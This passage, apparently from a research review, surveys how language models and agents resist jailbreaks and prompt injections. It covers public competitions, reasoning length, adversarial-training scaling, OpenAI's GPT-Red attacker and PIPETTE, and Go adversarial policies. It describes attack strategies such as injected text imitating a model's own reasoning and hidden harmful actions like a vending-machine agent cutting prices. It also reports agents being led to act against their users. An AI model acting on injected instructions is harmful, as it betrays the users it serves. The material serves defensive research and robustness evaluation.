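On this account, a model's robustness depends on who is attacking it. A deployed model becomes easier to jailbreak as better attackers appear, even if nobody changes it. Panfilov and colleagues also predict that people will find newer models harder to jailbreak, because human ability stays roughly fixed. That prediction is less reassuring if people can use newer models to help them attack.

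These results support the capability argument more strongly than those of Howe and colleagues, but safety training again confounds them. Panfilov and colleagues use exam scores as a proxy for defensive ability because companies do not publish how much computation they spend on safety training. Newer models probably have both higher scores and more safety training, so the curve cannot separate the effects of the two. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety tuning. The overall fit for target models excludes these four, although they are the clearest evidence that something other than capability affects robustness.

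Panfilov and colleagues found the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found, although they describe the two findings as consistent. Ren and colleagues scored the share of attacks that failed, so their negative correlations mean that more capable models were easier to jailbreak. The studies differ in their models, attacks and mix of safety training. Among released models, the correlation between capability and robustness can apparently be positive or negative, depending on which models researchers include.

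### Agents in two public competitions

Public competitions test models against people who adapt their attacks and have money at stake. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break the rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping for a user or handling medical records. Attackers eventually got every model to fail on every type of target behaviour. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

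More capable models were somewhat harder to attack on average, but this did not hold consistently between individual models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability benchmarks, but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

A successor competition tested only indirect injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. For example, an injected email might make an assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

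Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are not comparable with the 27.1% from 2025, because that competition counted sessions instead of attempts and did not require attacks to stay hidden. Attackers still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31, which was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the data are compatible with correlations from about −0.74, a strong protective effect, to about 0.29, a weak harmful one. They therefore can't show that capability has no effect, but they do show that it is a poor guide to an individual model's robustness. Gemini 2.5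 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, but attacks succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against the first and 4.8% against the second.

Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were more robust: attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. Greater capability could explain this, but so could larger models learning more from the same safety training, as Howe and colleagues suspect of Qwen2.5 Instruct. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that model family and training recipe matter more than raw capability.

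They also replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition. These worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap probably comes from how the attacks were chosen, since some were included because they had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none were included for having worked on Gemini 3 Pro. Gray Swan has kept running the competition, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

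### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. Varying the length of reasoning allows a cleaner comparison than varying model size, because researchers can test the same model, with the same safety training, at several lengths. Zaremba and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training on the tasks they studied and without telling the models what kind of attack to expect.

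In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker filled that space with examples designed to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In another test, the attacker injected text into web pages to make the model output "COMPROMISED" instead of answering a factual question. In most settings, enough reasoning also reduced the success rate of this attack to zero.

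When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the right answer, the attack's success rate first rose with reasoning time and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues believe that the model needed some reasoning to work out the answer the attacker wanted, and that with more reasoning it could resist the attack.

Longer reasoning also helped against a collection of 35 known jailbreaks, but made little difference when an attacking model could freely reword harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. They list four things a model needs in order to respond safely:

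1. It must be able to tell instructions from data.
2. Someone must have written rules about what it may do.
3. It must know those rules.
4. It must apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases.

Their experiments show that reasoning helps with the fourth. Reasoning cannot make up for a rule that doesn't say whether general information about privacy tools is acceptable. But a model that has learned a clear rule is more likely to follow it under attack if it has time to reason. This is a narrower form of the capability argument, and it has better evidence.

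The gains were smaller against people. Forty human testers tried to make o1-preview, run at five levels of reasoning, break OpenAI's content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between were almost the same, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts. When the testers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

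*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found even less benefit from reasoning. Turning it on made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference for o3-mini. This may be because participants could keep changing their approach, while many of Zaremba and colleagues' best results came from fixed attacks or attackers with a limited budget. Doubling the number of attempts needed to break a model would also do little to protect it when thousands of people are attacking it.

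One result from 2026 suggests that reasoning may make models more robust. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,449 attacks on Kimi K2, and 35% succeeded without reasoning, compared with 30% with it. The real benefit may be larger, because some of the attacks had already beaten the reasoning version. But this compares only one pair of models, which may also differ in their training. Most of the other models in that competition ran with reasoning switched off, so attack success rates against them are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

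Reasoning also creates new weaknesses. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made models think less, which left o1-mini in particular easier to attack. Defenders can watch for answers that follow unusually little reasoning. In both competitions, participants wrote text that imitated the model's reasoning, so that a harmful action appeared to have already been considered and approved. This was the most successful strategy in the later competition, succeeding in 4.3% of attempts.

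Longer reasoning can even make a model less robust if the attacker can see or exploit the intermediate steps. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) tested several open reasoning models and found that longer reasoning helped or did no harm when only the final answer counted, but consistently made the models less robust when the steps counted too. This could happen because each step is another chance to leak information. If each step has a 0.1% chance of revealing a secret that the model is supposed to keep, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000, even if the final answer never contains the secret.

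## Language models and agents trained against an attacker

Training on attacks made models of every size much more robust, while increasing model size without such training did not reliably make them harder to fool. Howe and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned classifiers in rounds, adding 200 new GCG attacks to the training pool each round. The classifiers were Pythia models with up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes, and the gains held against a stronger version of the same attack.

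Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, so they learned more from each attacked example, but they still needed more compute overall. Searching for attacks and training on them both require running the whole network many times, so the compute per round grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would use the same compute only if it needed a tenth of the rounds, and the reduction in rounds was smaller than that. A large model that started out more robust than a small one stayed more robust, but adversarial training did not widen the gap.

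### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also looked at what happens when attacker and defender both get more compute. For each size of Pythia on the spam task, they plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line on this plot has the form

attack compute = k × (defence compute)^s

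where s is the slope and k is a constant for that model size. When the defender doubles its spending, the attacker has to multiply its own by 2^s to keep the same success rate. At a slope of 1, the attacker has to double its spending too. At a slope of 0.5, to take an invented figure, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much, and the defender has to quadruple its compute to make the attacker double.

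The measured slope was below 1 at every size, so attacks succeed more often if both sides double their compute. The slope was even lower when the attacker used a method the model had not trained against.

A slope describes how fast compute requirements grow, not how large they are. In one test on the spam task, the defender used 0.001% of the model's pretraining compute for adversarial training. An attacker who used a millionth of the pretraining compute on each email succeeded 50% of the time before this training and less than 10% after it. At that attack strength, attacking ten emails takes as much compute as the defender's entire adversarial training. The defender trains only once, while the attacker needs compute for every input, although this may matter little to an attacker who needs only one success.

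The lines for larger models also lie higher and further to the left on the plot, so the attacker needs more compute to overcome a given amount of defence. If this trend continues, large enough models will take more compute to attack than to defend, even though the attacker has the advantage at each fixed size. This extrapolates a long way from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. The slope also depends on the training method. Howe and colleagues note that generating training attacks with GCG takes a lot of compute, and that training with less compute-intensive attacks on a model's activations might reduce the attacker's advantage.

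### How the defender's costs grow with size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the public data from these experiments to estimate how much more compute a defender needs for a larger model, including the compute used to search for attacks as well as to train. A model met the target if the attack success rate was at most 10% under 128 steps of GCG at two evaluations in a row, with clean accuracy staying within two percentage points of its starting value. Canale registered the method publicly before looking at the outcomes.

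Across eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed on the spam task grew as

defence compute ∝ N^0.60

where N is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much compute (10^0.60 ≈ 4.0), or between 2.6 and 6 times as much at the ends of the interval. The number of training examples needed falls as N^−0.42, so the larger model needs about 2.6 times fewer examples, but each one costs about ten times as much.

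All the Pythia models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute grows in proportion to their size. Defence compute grows more slowly, falling from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

An exponent below 1 favours the defender here, while a slope below 1 favoured the attacker in the earlier plot. The results are compatible because Canale fixes the strength of the attack and compares the compute needed for defence with the compute used for pretraining as models grow, while Howe and colleagues fix the size of the model and increase the attacker's compute.

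The exponent was also below 1 on the other three tasks, at 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for comparing passwords and 0.49 for comparing word lengths, though the last estimate was too imprecise for Canale to draw a conclusion. A more serious problem is that the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, while the attack grew from 8 to 64 steps during training for both. Small models therefore trained for many more rounds against weak attacks, which probably inflated their training compute and made the exponent look lower than it is. The four smallest models did share a recipe, but the estimate from them is 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the matter.

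The exponent is also specific to a particular kind of attack. When the defender trained on random strings of tokens instead of GCG's optimised ones, no model of any size reached the 10% target against GCG.

### GPT-Red and its training loop

GCG adds a few tokens to a classifier's input, but an attack on an agent may be a whole email or web page, and it has to work while the agent carries out a long task. Developers have therefore begun using language models as attackers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looked for weaknesses in the company's browser agent.

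GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies this idea on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.5 to attack, using about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production GPT-5 model. They argue that collections of attacks written by people or by language models not trained to attack are too small, so a defender learns their particular patterns and still fails against an attacker who adapts. They group Google's 2025 report on defending Gemini with earlier work that either prompted a language model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few settings.

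The attacker works under a restrictive threat model. It can alter only one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unprivileged files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that it may change, but it has no access to the defender's parameters. It can, however, test drafts on the defender a limited number of times before it submits a final attack. Each step of training then works as follows:

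1. OpenAI's software picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker, such as sending simulated private data to an outside address.
2. The attacker writes drafts, tries them on the defender, studies the results and submits a final version.
3. Programs and language-model judges check that the attack is legitimate. An attack that breaks the restrictions earns nothing.
4. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
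5. Both models receive rewards for what happened, and reinforcement learning updates both.

OpenAI had already used most of the tasks to train its models' ordinary abilities, including web browsing, email, calendars and programming. Reusing them gives the attacker a wide range of settings and lets the defender practise resisting attacks during the kind of work it will do for users. Some attacks are pictures, such as a doctored advertisement in a screenshot.

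For indirect injections, the attacker is rewarded if a legitimate attack achieves its goal. The defender must both ignore the injected instruction and complete the user's task, so it gains nothing by stopping, as with He and colleagues' reward. For direct injections, a program usually checks whether the defender followed the higher-ranking instruction, and the rewards are often zero-sum.

Jailbreaks need a different score because there may be no legitimate task to complete. A rubric measures how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise the score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, since the reply would give the attacker no new information. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, pictures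 and long conversations than on text injections.

### Varied defenders and frozen attackers

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. Wallace and colleagues fixed this by training it against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack worked on all of them. In one run, they trained an attacker against nine defenders with frozen parameters, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

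Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but were worse against unfamiliar ones. In self-play, where the defender also learned, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker was not simply forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones.

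The clearest evidence that training against a learning attacker produces a more robust defender than training against a frozen one comes from a controlled comparison by Wallace and colleagues. Using the instruction-hierarchy tasks of Guo and colleagues, they trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a frozen language model that wrote attacks from a prompt, a frozen model that could also test its drafts on the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. On held-out tests of resistance to direct injections, the defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

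All three defenders trained on attacks, so the experiment compares weaker and stronger forms of explicit training. Self-play also requires compute to train the attacker, which isn't needed when the attacker is frozen. The experiment covers only direct injections against a small model. There is no equivalent comparison for the full GPT-Red system, which would require training GPT-5.6 once with GPT-Red's attacks and once without.

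GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, according to OpenAI's public announcement. Human participants had managed 13%. It also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

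### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. To make the tests harder than the training, Wallace and colleagues ranked sets of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset in each area out of training, and left out agentic programming entirely. GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender rose above 50% on all of these tests and reached 89% on the best one. Errors in the automatic scoring could keep even a perfect defender below 100%.

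In a repeat of the competition exercise, GPT-Red could test its drafts and attack each model afresh. Its average success rate fell with each generation of models from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% per attempt for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack people had written for the 2025 competition, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one case as a failure.

The most dramatic result is for attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, of which GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 already had substantial robustness training, though without a strong automated attacker, so the difference can't show how much explicit training adds to ordinary training. It is better evidence that the strength of the attacks used in training matters, since a model with substantial robustness training can still fail almost every time against a type of attack its training did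 not cover. Even this interpretation is uncertain, because the two models are several releases apart.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A likely reason is that an agent cannot ignore a whole web page or email that contains an injection, because it needs the rest of the text to do its job.

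### One attempt or two hundred

Developers now publish many such rates, but some give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while others give the chance that at least one of 10, 15 or 200 attempts does. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

A rate of 4% per attempt would then become 46% over 15 attempts. Real rates usually rise more slowly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan, the company behind the public competitions, tested a very strong attack against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For ten and 100 attempts, the formula gives 38% and 99%. The most likely explanation is that the model tends to fail in certain scenarios and resists the attack in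 others, however often the attacker tries.

The setting can matter even more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted programming environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards around the model reduced the 78.6% rate to 57.1%.

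Safeguards helped the browser agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 much more, reducing the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety. The rate without safeguards is the better measure of how resistant training made the model itself. That rate was 50.7% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 5.9% for Mythos Preview, a more advanced model that Anthropic had not made generally available.

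Among models from several developers, Anthropic's newer ones do best on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, it described the model's result on Gray Swan's injection benchmark as the best yet. Claude Opus 5 has since done slightly better on what appears to be the same test. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives Opus 5's attack success rate as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 2.6% within 15 for Mythos 5. The rate for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, was 16.5%.

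These results show how well finished models resist attacks, but not why. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic as one of the developers that reward models for resisting attacks during reinforcement learning, so explicit training probably contributed. But the models also differ in size, pretraining and much else, and the published rates do not separate the effects of these factors.

On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, only slightly less than the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own tests had shown clear progress from one generation to the next. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, which may have given it most of the benefit. Another possibility is that training on GPT-Red's attacks helps most against similar attacks. Either way, the improvement OpenAI measured with its own attacker poorly predicted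 the improvement on this outside test.

### The GPT-6 series

OpenAI expanded the same approach for its next model, and this time an outside test showed a large gain. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt, so the share of successful attacks fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%, so that test can measure almost no further progress.

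Gray Swan tested the same model on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions, covering programming, tool use and operating a computer. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is roughly a threefold reduction, and slightly more if both figures are converted to single attempts with the formula above. The outside test again shows a smaller gain than OpenAI's own, but the gain is still substantial. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so some of the gain may come from those instead of from training on attacks.

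| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Injection benchmark, as given by Schneier | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
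| GPT-5.5 | Same benchmark | – | 20.8% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same benchmark | – | 20.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, as given by OpenAI | – | 27.0% in 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same test | – | 8.5% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, competition scenarios | Under 4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect injections | 0.21% | – |

Attack success rates for the same model can differ widely between tests. A single attempt against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time on the benchmark and 31.5% of the time in the browser, where an adaptive attacker kept rewriting its attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol also has two different rates for 15 attempts, 20.0% and 27.0%, so the two tests must differ in their attacks or their settings. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different tests, so they don't show that Astra is about four times as easy to attack. If Astra's rate differed between the tests in the same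 proportion as GPT-5.6 Sol's, it would be about 6.3% on the first benchmark, which is still three times that of Opus 5.

Astra also resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models, including those from attackers not used in its training. OpenAI tested it against attackers that adapt over a long conversation, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt within the attacker's budget.

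The next release lost some of this robustness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI responded by adjusting the point at which the models refuse high-risk requests.

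## Whether trained robustness carries over to new attacks

The main objection to explicit robustness training is that a model mostly learns to resist the attacks it has seen. Developers can train only on attacks they have found, and real attackers can look for others. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are consistent with this objection, since it improved much more against OpenAI's own attacker than on an outside benchmark. Adaptive attacks also beat most of the published defences that researchers tried them on in 2025, so the worry is well founded.

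How much of a problem this is depends on how new the attack is. An attack can be new in three ways:

- It can be a stronger version of an attack used in training, for example the same search run for longer.
- It can use a different method within the same threat model, such as another way of choosing tokens to add to the end of a prompt.
- It can fall under a different threat model, for example because the attacker adds text in a place that the training attacks never touched.

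Developers sometimes narrow the threat model without meaning to. If they train only on attacks that add text at the end of an email, they implicitly assume that attackers will add it there, but a spammer writes the whole email and can put anything anywhere in it.

### Other methods and other positions

Howe and colleagues tested their GCG-trained classifiers against all three kinds of novelty. The classifiers remained robust to a stronger version of GCG.

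BEAST, a different attack method, builds a 25-token ending one token at a time. At each step, it tries seven next tokens for each of the seven most promising endings so far, then keeps the best seven of the 49 results. Training on GCG made models of every size more robust to BEAST, roughly in proportion to their gains against GCG, with no advantage for larger models.

BEAST is a weaker attack than GCG, however, so this was the easier direction for transfer. Howe and colleagues also trained models on random tokens and then attacked them with GCG. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved less. The researchers suspect that simple defences are enough to bring down a success rate near 100%, but that getting it below 50% takes more sophisticated defences, which models don't learn from random tokens.

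Howe and colleagues then kept GCG but moved the added tokens away from the end of the prompt, using Pythia models on the spam task. When the tokens came 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness. Small models improved more slowly as training went on, and some stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, the training did not reliably help models of any size. This last result is less certain than the others because the test was run only once per model. Changing the first tokens forces the model to reprocess the whole prompt, which takes much more compute.

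The models may therefore have learned partly to discount strange text near the end of an email, rather than to judge the email regardless of any strange text in it. Larger models handled the smaller move better, so the largest current models might also handle the bigger one. These tests don't show whether they would, because the models tested were much smaller.

### Swapped words and inserted text

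Threat models can also differ in the kind of change an attacker makes. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied retrievers and rerankers, which score how relevant a passage is to a search query, and reward models, which score how good a chatbot's answer is. It is easy to tell when an attack on such a model has worked, because a bad text gets a higher score than a good one.

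Some of their attacks edit existing words, for example by using gradients to choose tokens to swap. Others insert new text. One inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the score rises. Another inserts the search query into an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage ranks first.

The table gives results for the reranker. The second column is the average number of edits the token-swapping attack needed, counting each failed attack as 512 edits, the maximum.

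| Training | Token swaps: edits needed | Inserted sentence: success | Inserted query: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 62 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Token swaps | 178 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| PGD on embeddings | 76 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Inserted text | 52 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Several attacks combined | 151 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training on token swaps almost tripled the number of swaps an attacker needed but had practically no effect on attacks that insert text. Training on inserted text almost eliminated those attacks but made token swaps slightly easier. Robustness did carry over in some cases, such as reward models, where training on inserted text raised the number of token swaps needed from 94 to 142, more than PGD training did. But a developer could not have relied on this, because the same training did not help the reranker resist token swaps.

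Combined training gave the broadest protection, but it included simple typing errors and word changes, token swaps, PGD and inserted text, so most of the tests used attacks it had covered. The exception was a new but closely related attack in which a language model suggests natural-sounding replacement words. Combined training raised the number of edits this attack needed by about 30% for the retriever and reranker and 70% for the reward model, but at least 92% of the attacks still succeeded against each model. These success rates are less alarming than they look, because Tamber and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a very large budget. Combined training helped much more against gradient-guided token swaps, which were part of the training. The number of edits they needed more than doubled for the reranker and almost tripled for the reward model.

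Training against one threat model can also make a model worse under another. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. After Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the chat.

### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

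Developers usually collect training attacks with automated red-teaming tools. In their work on PIPETTE, published in November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether the tool that breaks a model most often provides the best training data. They compared two existing tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks.

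PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and produced 4,282. He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated jobs for agents, using three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. One was a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a chat, and the other two repeatedly rewrote the injection for up to about 250 attempts.

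The most successful attack on each copy worked 47.5% of the time against the one trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% of the time against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence, even though PISmith had been twice as good at breaking the model.

He and colleagues attribute this at least partly to repetition. When a tool finds a strategy that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it gets the most reward by reusing that strategy on the next task. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but they measure variety by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A company could therefore train its agent on thousands of successful attacks that are mostly the same attack reworded, as Zorz (2026) warns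 in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

To encourage new strategies, He and colleagues built a red-teaming tool with an extra reward:

extra reward = S × (1 − E)

S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. E measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the strategies already found explain the attack. To compute E, one language model describes the strategy behind each successful attack, an algorithm condenses the descriptions into a list of 32 basic strategies, and another language model grades how well these explain a new attack. A successful attack earns a bonus of 1 − E, so one with an E of 0.2 earns an extra 0.8. The list is rebuilt every 25 training steps, so a new strategy soon stops earning the bonus.

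The next table shows, for each tool, how many of the 40 test tasks the best of the three unseen attacks broke after training on that tool's attacks.

| Model | Type of training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

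PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but the difference is large only in the first row and is one or two tasks in the others. Even the gap between 19 and 11 could arise by chance about one time in ten if the two results were independent. These figures are good evidence that a higher success rate in red-teaming does not guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it usually produces a worse one.

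The PIPETTE column is stronger evidence that variety matters. On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE's tool broke 70.54% of the practice tasks, almost the same share as PISmith, yet reinforcement learning on its attacks left 8 test tasks vulnerable, compared with 19 for PISmith. Training on PIPETTE's attacks also gave the best results in the other three rows. However, PIPETTE collected somewhat more attacks than PISmith and sampled them differently, so He and colleagues do not claim that variety explains the whole gain. They also have not checked the language model's grades against human judgements.

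Other work also suggests that robustness carries over better when the training attacks are varied. Damianakis and Psounis report that in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adding generated attacks that clustered on two templates made training counterproductive, raising the success rate of an unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite a jailbreak study in which covering more strategies improved robustness to unseen attacks. The training set stayed the same size, so the number of attacks does not explain the improvement.

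The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. He and colleagues tested three models trained this way against the two attacks that rewrite their injections. The attacks' success rates ranged from 0% to 10%, and the agents completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before or slightly more.

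| Model | Tree search: before | Tree search: after | Genetic search: before | Genetic search: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40% | 2.5% | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50% | 5% | 92.5% | 10% |

These rates come from the same 40 tasks, which He and colleagues chose because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The tasks are therefore a stress test, and the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed on agent tasks in general. The sample is also small, so with 4 successes in 40, the true rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

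The attackers were also limited, because they used a language model with only 4 billion parameters and, although they learned from the agent's responses, weren't told how the defence worked. An attacker who knew that the agent checks whether each action serves the user's request could try to disguise the injected action as one that does.

### Go programs and their hardened versions

The board game Go allows a cleaner test, because the rules fix the threat model. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, so every new attack is a new method or a variation on an old one. Go programs also play far better, on average, than any human, and everyone agrees on what counts as losing.

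In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it plays better the more it searches ahead before each move. The researchers trained an attacker in many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

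The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. They then trained another attacker against the patched program, and this one exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and KataGo played as if the ring were safe when the whole ring was about to be captured.

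This ring attack won all 1,048 test games when the patched program played without search. It still won 95.7% when KataGo made 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker loses to amateurs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training games, and the hardened program no longer lost to the original attacker. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the hardened program. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slight variation on the same attack, using 8% as much compute as the defence. They also trained an attacker that found a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo made 512 search steps per move.

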